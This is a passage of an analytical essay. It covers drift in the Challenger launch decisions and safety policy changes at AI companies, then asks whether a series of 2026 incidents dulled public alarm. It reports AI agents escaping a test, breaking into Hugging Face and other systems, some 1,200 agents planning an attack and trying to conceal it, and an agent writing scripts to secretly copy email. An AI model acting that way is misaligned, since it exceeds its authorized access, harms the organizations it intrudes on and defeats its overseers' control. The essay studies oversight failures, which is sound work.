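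| February 1984 | 41-B | Erosion in two joints | Accepted that some erosion might recur |
| January 1985 | 51-C | Hot gas past the first ring in four joints, on the coldest launch so far | Called the risk acceptable |
| April 1985 | 51-B | A first ring that never sealed and a damaged second ring | Restricted further launches, then waived the restriction each time |
| October 1985 | 61-A | Hot gas past the first ring in two of the joints between segments | Did not mention it at the top-level review for the next flight |

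After flight 41-B, engineers calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed, so they concluded that it was safe to fly, with a margin of about 5 percent. On 51-B, one ring lost 0.171 inches, nearly twice the calculated maximum.

One precaution made damage to the seals more common. Before launch, technicians checked the seals by forcing air into the joints, and NASA raised the pressure to make the check more reliable. The air blew holes in the protective putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the seals. In the joints at the rocket nozzles, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 to 56 to 88 percent as the pressure went up. NASA and Thiokol knew the air could do this but kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure the seals had passed the check.

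Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint" after 51-B. Under it, nobody should launch until engineers had solved the problem or had good reason to think it would not occur on that flight. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and then for Challenger. The senior managers who approved the launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

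Mulloy testified that before each flight he had checked whether the latest damage was within "our experience base". By this standard, any damage a shuttle survived could help justify the next flight. The baseline moved, much as it did for the Americans who judged the weather against the last few years, even though NASA had the older standards on file.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, compared this reasoning to Russian roulette. NASA's managers claimed that the risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 100,000 per flight, while Feynman put it at about 1 in 100, as Allinson (1998) reports in *The "Cog in the Machine" Manifesto*, a critical review of Vaughan's book. If the risk is p on every flight, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is (1 − p)²⁴. That is 79 percent for a risk of 1 in 100 and more than 99.9 percent for a risk of 1 in 100,000. Because 24 safe flights were likely in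 both cases, they could hardly show which estimate was right.

### The night before the launch

Thiokol had reason to worry about the cold. In tests in early 1985, a ring at 75 °F (24 °C) lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds as the gap widened. At 50 °F (10 °C), it had still not regained contact after ten minutes.

The forecast for Challenger's launch was about 26 °F (−3 °C). On the evening of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by telephone that it should not launch with the rings below 53 °F (12 °C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. Someone on the call objected that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75 °F. Among the flights with damage, there was no clear link between the damage and temperature.

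Nobody had looked at the flights without damage until the commission included them. It found damage on only three of the 20 flights with rings at 66 °F or warmer, but on all four flights at 63 °F or colder. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four cold ones. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the commission chose the cutoff between cold and warm after seeing the data. But the engineer Roger Boisjoly, who argued hardest against the launch, had no evidence as strong when NASA asked him to quantify his concern.

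George Hardy, a senior Marshall official, said he was appalled by Thiokol's recommendation not to launch, but that he would not go against it. Thiokol's managers left the call for about half an hour. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then approved the launch.

Lund later told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that his company had always had to show NASA that the boosters were ready. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and they could not. Feynman pointed out that they couldn't have proved it, because damaged seals had held before. Each earlier flight that returned safely had made it harder to argue for stopping.

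### Mistake or misconduct?

Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recalls that she chose the Challenger disaster as an example of organizational misconduct because the commission had described managers breaking rules to launch on time. In the thirteenth month of the project, she discovered that the actions she had taken for violations complied with NASA's rules. She started again and concluded that the cause was "mistake, not misconduct".

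In Vaughan's account, ordinary work can lead an organization to accept warning signs without anyone doing wrong. She writes in *System Effects* that a flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, which persuaded engineers that they had fixed the problem. Strange incidents seemed unlikely to happen again, and frequent ones seemed routine. NASA halted flights for faults that looked clearly dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct, but would not delay the schedule to investigate an ambiguous fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. People who had followed every procedure believed that they had done all they could for safety.

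Warnings could also be lost without anyone hiding them. Senior NASA managers depended on project teams for their analysis, and the analysis got shorter on its way up. After the cold flight in January 1985, an 18-page briefing had shrunk to a one-page chart by the time it reached the top-level review, and the chart did not mention temperature. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, an article by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes her as rejecting Feynman's comparison to Russian roulette. Someone playing Russian roulette knows there is a bullet in the gun, whereas NASA's people sincerely believed it was safe to fly.

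Allinson objects that the word "mistake" suggests a harmless slip and obscures who is responsible. He quotes Vaughan as saying that top officials "purposefully weakened the internal safety system". NASA chose Thiokol even though its design ranked last of four, and the commission confirms that cost decided the choice. No one warned the crew about the seals. In Allinson's view, managers who followed the rules that night are still to blame, because the situation called for breaking them.

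Vaughan's explanation is convincing for the managers and engineers who reviewed the seals. Allinson's criticism is stronger for the officials who bought the cheaper design and cut the safety staff, because they could see what they were giving up. He is less fair when he says that Vaughan makes the disaster inevitable. In *System Effects* she argues that it might have been prevented, since years of warnings gave NASA time to change course. Some of the engineers never accepted the damage. Robert Ebeling of Thiokol thought the company should stop shipping boosters until it had fixed the seals, but he said he had not told "the right people."

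### Four mechanisms at AI companies

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI companies are prone to the same drift. They take four mechanisms from Challenger, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019.

Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. At NASA the pressure came from the launch schedule and budget, while in AI it comes from competition between companies and rivalry between the United States and China. Barkett and colleagues claim that people who urge caution at AI companies now have to win the argument, as Thiokol's engineers had to. But they support this claim with general works on AI races, and have no account from inside a release decision comparable to Lund's testimony.

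Past success gives false assurance when people treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety. When a company releases an AI model and nothing terrible happens, its staff may trust the model and the tests it passed, and expect less trouble from the next one. This inference is weaker for AI than it was for the space shuttle, because NASA flew much the same boosters 24 times, while AI models keep changing.

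Information can also get trapped within divisions, which Vaughan calls structural secrecy. The operators at Three Mile Island could not work out what was happening inside the reactor, and they had grown used to handling minor faults without reporting them. At an AI company, a safety team may find a problem that never reaches the people who decide on a release. As evidence, Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who left AI companies and complained publicly that products came first. These accounts deserve attention, but people who resign in protest may not be typical of their colleagues.

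In their view, weakened independent oversight is the most advanced of the four. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the American aviation regulator was supposed to check, and the regulator's managers overruled its engineers. AI companies mostly write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. Outsiders struggle to check them because people mainly gain the necessary expertise by building the systems.

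Barkett and colleagues say that their argument is conceptual and that they have no "smoking gun". They cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face, but one escape does not show that standards had been slipping. The facts they collect are consistent with drift, but also with organizations learning under difficult conditions. They add that AI companies are far more aware of such risks than NASA was.

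Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of cases is another limitation. All three cases ended in disaster, so they can show how drift works but not how often it leads to disaster. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, from railways to healthcare. If drift is that common, finding it at a company is only weak evidence that the company is heading for a catastrophe.

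### Are safety policies getting looser?

Barkett and colleagues propose that outsiders could test whether a company is learning or normalizing deviance by comparing successive versions of its safety policy and noting what happened before each change. If it is learning, the changes should follow new information about safety. If it is normalizing deviance, they should follow competitors' moves, the wording should become more permissive, and clauses about matching competitors should become more entrenched.

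The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The October 2024 version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of danger without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar clause to its own policy in April 2025, saying that it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause, and if Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to stop.

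These clauses have become more entrenched, as the normalization account predicts. Anthropic defended them by arguing that the world could end up less safe if careful companies paused while others carried on. It also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that no company could meet the strictest requirements alone. OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had really changed before making any adjustment, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

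An organization may loosen a rule because it has learned something. Suppose a company pledges to pause once a model passes a certain biology test, and careful trials then show that such models give novices no real help in making a weapon. Dropping the pledge would then be sensible. Anthropic's point about unclear thresholds also reflects learning, since people found out how hard the measurements were only by trying to make them. Its point about competitors is different, because a rival's progress does not make Anthropic's own models safer. Version 3.0 also introduced regular public risk reports, so the policy became looser in one respect and stricter in another.

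The shuttle decisions show a weakness in the test. NASA accepted more erosion after new calculations and laboratory experiments, and no competitor was involved, so a researcher applying the test would probably have classed the decisions as learning. The experiments did provide new information, but they measured how much rubber a ring could lose. The danger on Challenger's last morning was that cold rubber would respond too slowly. Timing is also a poor guide in AI, where companies release important models so often that almost any policy change will come soon after a release.

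Anthropic's change also differs from what happened at NASA because the company announced it, whereas NASA's senior managers did not know about Mulloy's waivers. People who publicly give up a rule and explain why still notice that they are departing from it. They have made a choice, in Allinson's sense, and others can hold them responsible for it. Drift could still follow if each later concession seemed small compared with the last.

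California and Illinois have passed audit laws for AI companies, which the companies cannot rewrite as they can their own policies. The 737 MAX suggests how such audits could still fail. An audit protects people only if the auditors are free to displease the company, which depends on who chooses and pays them.

### What might stop the drift

Barkett and colleagues suggest that companies produce new evidence of safety for each new system, without relying on the record of earlier ones. At each step of a release, this would put the burden of proof back on those who want to go ahead.

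NASA already had a rule like this. Before every flight, contractors certified in writing that their parts were ready, and several levels of managers reviewed the evidence. Thiokol signed its certificate for Challenger on 9 January 1986 without mentioning the O-rings. So the requirement can become routine, particularly in AI, where nobody yet knows how to prove that a model will behave in use as it did in testing. It would work better alongside another of their proposals, to let people outside the chain of managers who want to ship the product halt a release.

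Barkett and colleagues also recommend that, before a release, staff imagine that the system has caused a disaster and write down the decisions that led to it. The exercise takes little effort and could bring out risks that people had accepted without saying so. But six months before Challenger, Boisjoly had foreseen the failure quite accurately, warning Thiokol's management in a memo that a failed joint could mean "loss of human life", and his company still gave the engineers working on the seals little support. Barkett and colleagues would therefore require managers to answer safety objections in writing, and would pass the objections upwards by a route that avoids the managers under pressure. The two Marshall memos of the 1970s might have received an answer under such a rule.

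Outside investigators are probably the most valuable of these safeguards and the hardest to keep independent. After Challenger, the commission recommended a central safety office with its own funding and direct authority over safety throughout NASA. Vaughan reports that NASA created the office but did not give it that authority. The safety staff at each NASA centre were still funded by the activities they were supposed to oversee, and later budget cuts reduced their numbers.

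In February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing its crew of seven, because a piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Foam had been coming off for years, and NASA had come to accept this too. The investigators recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for schedules or costs.

Barkett and colleagues want the same separation for AI, with evaluators who do not depend on the companies for money or access. Their model is the American board that investigates transport accidents and publishes its findings in full. But that board does most of its work after a crash, and they fear that a large AI failure could be impossible to recover from or even understand. So they would add an anonymous, no-fault reporting system like the one American aviation has for near misses. Such a system could have helped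 Ebeling in 1985, when he had told the wrong people.

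## Did the AI incidents of 2026 still cause alarm?

Between July and November 2026, AI companies disclosed a series of cases in which their agents had got into computer systems without permission. These cases offer a test of whether repetition dulls alarm. If people habituate to such news, a later incident should draw a weaker response than a comparable earlier one. The response might instead grow with repetition, which psychologists call sensitization.

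People did not learn of the incidents in the order they happened. The security company Manifold Security lists 59 publicly reported cases from July 2025 to September 2026. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, companies took a median of 70 days after the agent's first action to disclose a case. A break-in from May could therefore reach the news after one from July, so the table below uses disclosure dates.

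### The incidents and what came next

Most of the incidents in the table appear in The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Babel's *A fear of AI has overshadowed wars in the US* or Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?*. The third column lists what happened after each incident, though the incident did not always cause it.

| Became public | Incident | What came next |
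|---|---|---|
| 16 to 21 July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. | OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, and 1,386 employees of AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". |
| 30 July | Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organizations during evaluations. | Anthropic halted outside security evaluations and paused some of its training. |
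| Early September | OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki for programmers in the spring. | OpenAI acknowledged it after Reuters had reported it. |
| By mid-September | Meta's agents had broken into another company's systems. | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. |
| By 30 September | An OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June. | OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. |
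| By 30 September | A Google model had entered the systems of three companies in May. | Six technology executives signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, and the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it was investigating the industry. |

OpenAI and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, both called the first incident unprecedented (Shah, 2026, *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*). Delangue demanded OpenAI's full records and challenged the company to give $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence.

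### The public reacted seven weeks late

Alarm peaked in September, whereas simple habituation would have made it peak in July and then fade. OpenAI had admitted its part in the attack on 21 July. In late August it published its own investigation, alongside one by independent researchers, and the attack turned out to be much larger than anyone had suspected. Some 1,200 agents had taken part in planning it and trying to cover it up. These findings did not set off a general alarm, even though Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers, wrote that the incident felt more than halfway to a full takeover by AI.

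The alarm came after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had worked at Anthropic for four months, publicly resigned. He wrote that people in the industry sincerely believed AI could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. *America's great AI freakout has begun*, a *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times, describes the week that followed. Posts by Coxon and a colleague drew hundreds of millions of views. Views of Wikipedia's article on existential risk from AI rose more than tenfold, to a record. Nate Soares, who had spent years warning that AI could cause human extinction, sold more copies of his book that Wednesday than he usually sold in a week.

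Soares's message was old, so novelty can't explain the response. In March, a documentary on the same subject got a mixed reception and had less impact than its director, Daniel Roher, had expected. In September, his friends and family began calling to ask how worried they should be. One explanation is sensitization, meaning that a summer of break-ins may have made people more willing to believe a warning they had previously ignored. The *Journal* took this view, describing worries that had simmered until they boiled over.

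Another explanation is that the story came from an insider, Coxon, who had just left a leading laboratory, rather than from a technical report about 1,200 agents. Allies of the Trump administration and the technology industry suggested that non-profits had coordinated his exit to win favourable regulation. Coxon said that he had consulted other people who had left AI companies but had made the decision himself, and that nobody could manufacture such a response. The evidence for coordination in the *Journal*'s account is thin, consisting of past ties between research organizations and the laboratories' staff.

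The September alarm was also largely about extinction, while the incidents were break-ins. The alarm shows that people could still be frightened about AI after seven weeks of bad news, but it is not evidence of how they reacted to each new break-in.

### Searches and polls

Search data confirm the September peak but can exaggerate its size. Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de inteligencia artificial?* reports that Google searches for "will AI kill us all?" rose by more than 5,000 percent from August to September, but the increase may look so large because hardly anyone searched for the phrase in August. The article also draws on a report by the maker of a learning app, which has some interest in a story about people who want to learn survival skills.

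In Hungary, searches for "Hugging Face" rose in August and again in September, according to Portfolio's *Egyre aggasztóbb hírek jönnek a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026). Searches for Amodei and Altman rose only in September. All of these search volumes were tiny compared with those for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which showed no clear jump, so most Hungarians who looked up a chatbot in September probably just wanted to use one.

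Public opinion about AI changed less than public attention to it. In May, before any of these disclosures, 71 percent of Americans told YouGov that AI was progressing too fast (Çelebi 2026, *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly*). AP-NORC's October figure, reported by Scripps News, was 64 percent, though the two polls are only loosely comparable. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported during the September uproar that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it.

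Poll questions about particular risks relate more closely to the incidents. In the ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, taken after the White House accord, 73 percent of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH. Majorities in both parties were worried about hacking, although Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction (40 percent against 24). Without an earlier round of the same questions, it is unclear whether concern about hacking had risen or fallen, but after three months of disclosures, most people had not come to see it as a minor risk.

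Hardly any Americans had suffered from the incidents. Edelman's *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* compared surveys that Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos ran in June and September. It found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. Most Americans, then, kept hearing the news without being harmed, just as the students in the app store experiment kept seeing warnings without consequence. Alarm about AI agents could fade in the same way if the reports keep coming and people's own bank accounts stay safe.

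People who work closely with AI were already calmer. At an event in the San Francisco Bay Area that same week, an executive coach spoke to about a dozen chief executives, and none took seriously the idea that AI could threaten humanity. He told the *Journal* that they see its mistakes up close. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) described a similar mismatch, calling the technology "underwhelming in daily use and terrifying in its trajectory". The executives may have learned something from experience, but the mistakes of today's office software are little evidence of what a later model could do. Their businesses also depended on AI.

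### The companies' responses grew

OpenAI reacted more strongly as the incidents accumulated. Its August pause covered only training aimed at preparing models for release, but in late September it stopped nearly all training and testing involving tool use for its most capable models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counted this as OpenAI's second training pause since July and wrote that the incidents had gone from a trickle to a flood. Days later *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

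The letter and Amodei's essay both expressed alarm about AI. The letter's 1,386 signatories asked the American government to join an international effort to limit AI's autonomous development. According to The Irish Times' *‘A lot of ’em can’t even spell AI’* (2026), Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon's post. He warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

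Severity probably explains part of this escalation. OpenAI knew of a larger problem in September than in July, and a company that keeps finding new cases has reason to respond more strongly each time. It also found more cases because it was looking for them. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents, most of which had caused no known real-world harm. The number of disclosures therefore depends partly on how hard companies were searching.

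AI Central's *Profitable Panic* gives the pauses less weight. OpenAI diverted only 5 to 10 percent of its computing power to safety monitoring, and its commercial products kept running. Mark Chen, a senior OpenAI executive, said that the company would not "shoot ourselves in the foot" by falling far behind. A training pause still slows a company in a race, so it is better evidence of concern than a statement, but it is weak evidence that the company has changed its long-term plans.

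In October Altman told an audience at Stanford that he no longer expected "to be able to just patch all the bugs", and complained that the targets of attacks had been slow to prepare. Science and Culture's *Legal Liability for the AI Geniuses?* (2026) quotes him alongside Anthropic's chief security officer, Jason Clinton, who warned that the incidents would get worse. In July OpenAI had called one break-in unprecedented, and three months later its chief executive was treating some failures as unavoidable. That looks like a shift in what counted as normal, but he may simply have been right about the bugs, and one remark does not show the gradual loosening of standards that Vaughan found at NASA.

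### Governments followed the public

The US government did not respond to each incident separately. On 26 September, more than two months after the attack on Hugging Face, Marcus complained that the Trump administration had done nothing except invite Altman and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, to a state dinner. Several responses then came close together. The executives signed their accord on 29 September, and President Trump soon announced a "Super Intelligence Force". According to AI Central, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and two senators, a Republican and a Democrat, introduced a bill on accountability for AI agents.

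This burst of political responses came after the public alarm, which suggests that politicians were reacting to voters more than to any one break-in. Representative Josh Gottheimer told the *Journal* that two parents had stopped him at his daughter's field hockey game to ask what was going on. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation is an exception, since Axios reported that it began before OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on Hugging Face. It is listed among the responses only because an official confirmed it on 30 September.

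Politics explains the White House's behaviour better than habituation does. Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax, said that a smart president was the only guardrail AI needed, and vowed after the September incidents never to "stifle" it. The accord he hosted had no means of enforcement. He had never publicly shown much alarm for repeated incidents to reduce. Voters seem to have noticed his lack of concern, as polling in late November put approval of his handling of AI at 30 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026).

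The Australian government learned of the Medicare incident 84 days after it happened. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the stolen data was not confidential. Whether he was right to be calm depends on what he thought the incident showed, because a harmless theft can still prove that a company has lost track of its agents.

### How the coverage changed

Nobody seems to have counted articles about each incident, so the evidence on the press is weaker. Journalists did keep investigating, and Reuters revealed the attack on the German wiki, which OpenAI had not disclosed (MacDonald 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). By mid-September, some commentators thought the coverage excessive. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, argued that the obsession with doomsday distracted people from a deadlier problem, the decay of the agencies meant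 to protect the public.

AI Central complains more specifically that journalists cover AI incidents as they cover plane crashes, reporting the rare failure and leaving out the many occasions when nothing went wrong. It adds that each incident looked smaller on inspection. That is true of the false tip about an unsolved murder that an Anthropic model sent to a Philadelphia police website, because the tip went to the spam filter. It is less true of the Hugging Face incident, where the agents reached private data and credentials. The plane crash comparison also depends on a stable base rate, which aviation roughly has, but AI agents were becoming more capable and more common.

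By October, AI incidents had become a recurring subject. Science and Culture opened a rundown by remarking that it was hard to keep up with AI news. IT Brew asked security professionals what good "etiquette" for disclosing a rogue agent would look like, and people usually need etiquette only for things they expect to happen again. Editors and readers had grown used to the subject, but the security professionals were not complacent. One said the median wait of 70 days "might as well be two years".

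### October and November

The disclosures after September come closest to testing whether people had grown used to AI incidents. On 16 October OpenAI revealed four more, involving financial, medical and government data. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company rated two of them "critical" and had taken months to discover or disclose them. They sound at least as serious as the intrusion into the Medicare portal. The reaction seems to have been much smaller than in September, with no new wave of celebrity warnings and no further pause announced by OpenAI.

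Habituation predicts this, but other explanations fit too. OpenAI's September pause may still have been in force, in which case the company could not have paused the same work again. The incidents were also months old, so they were little evidence of whether the company's new safeguards worked. Nobody like Coxon resigned that week, either.

On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an outsider, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The agent never ran them, so even a fully alert public would have worried less about this than about the Hugging Face incident.

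Search data from October are no clearer. *Trump's super intelligence is rapidly catching up in the USA* (Cawley, 2026) reported that American searches for "super intelligence" tripled while interest in "AI" fell. But Trump had just adopted the phrase as his new name for AI, so people may have changed the term they searched for rather than how much attention they paid to AI.

One episode in November suggests sensitization. Outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security, told Fox News that a contact in the technology industry believed superintelligence could be responsible, although Mullin was 98 percent certain that the outages were not cyberattacks. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports the causes found so far: a router installation at the aviation agency, a software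 bug at the bank and a shortage of network capacity at Microsoft. A year earlier, a cabinet member would probably not have mentioned superintelligence as a possible cause of such outages.

Researchers could use Wikipedia's daily view counts to check how much views of its page on existential risk rose after each disclosure. A smaller rise in October than in September would have more than one possible explanation, because the incidents differed in severity and only one coincided with a famous resignation. A clean test would need another break-in as serious as the one at Hugging Face.
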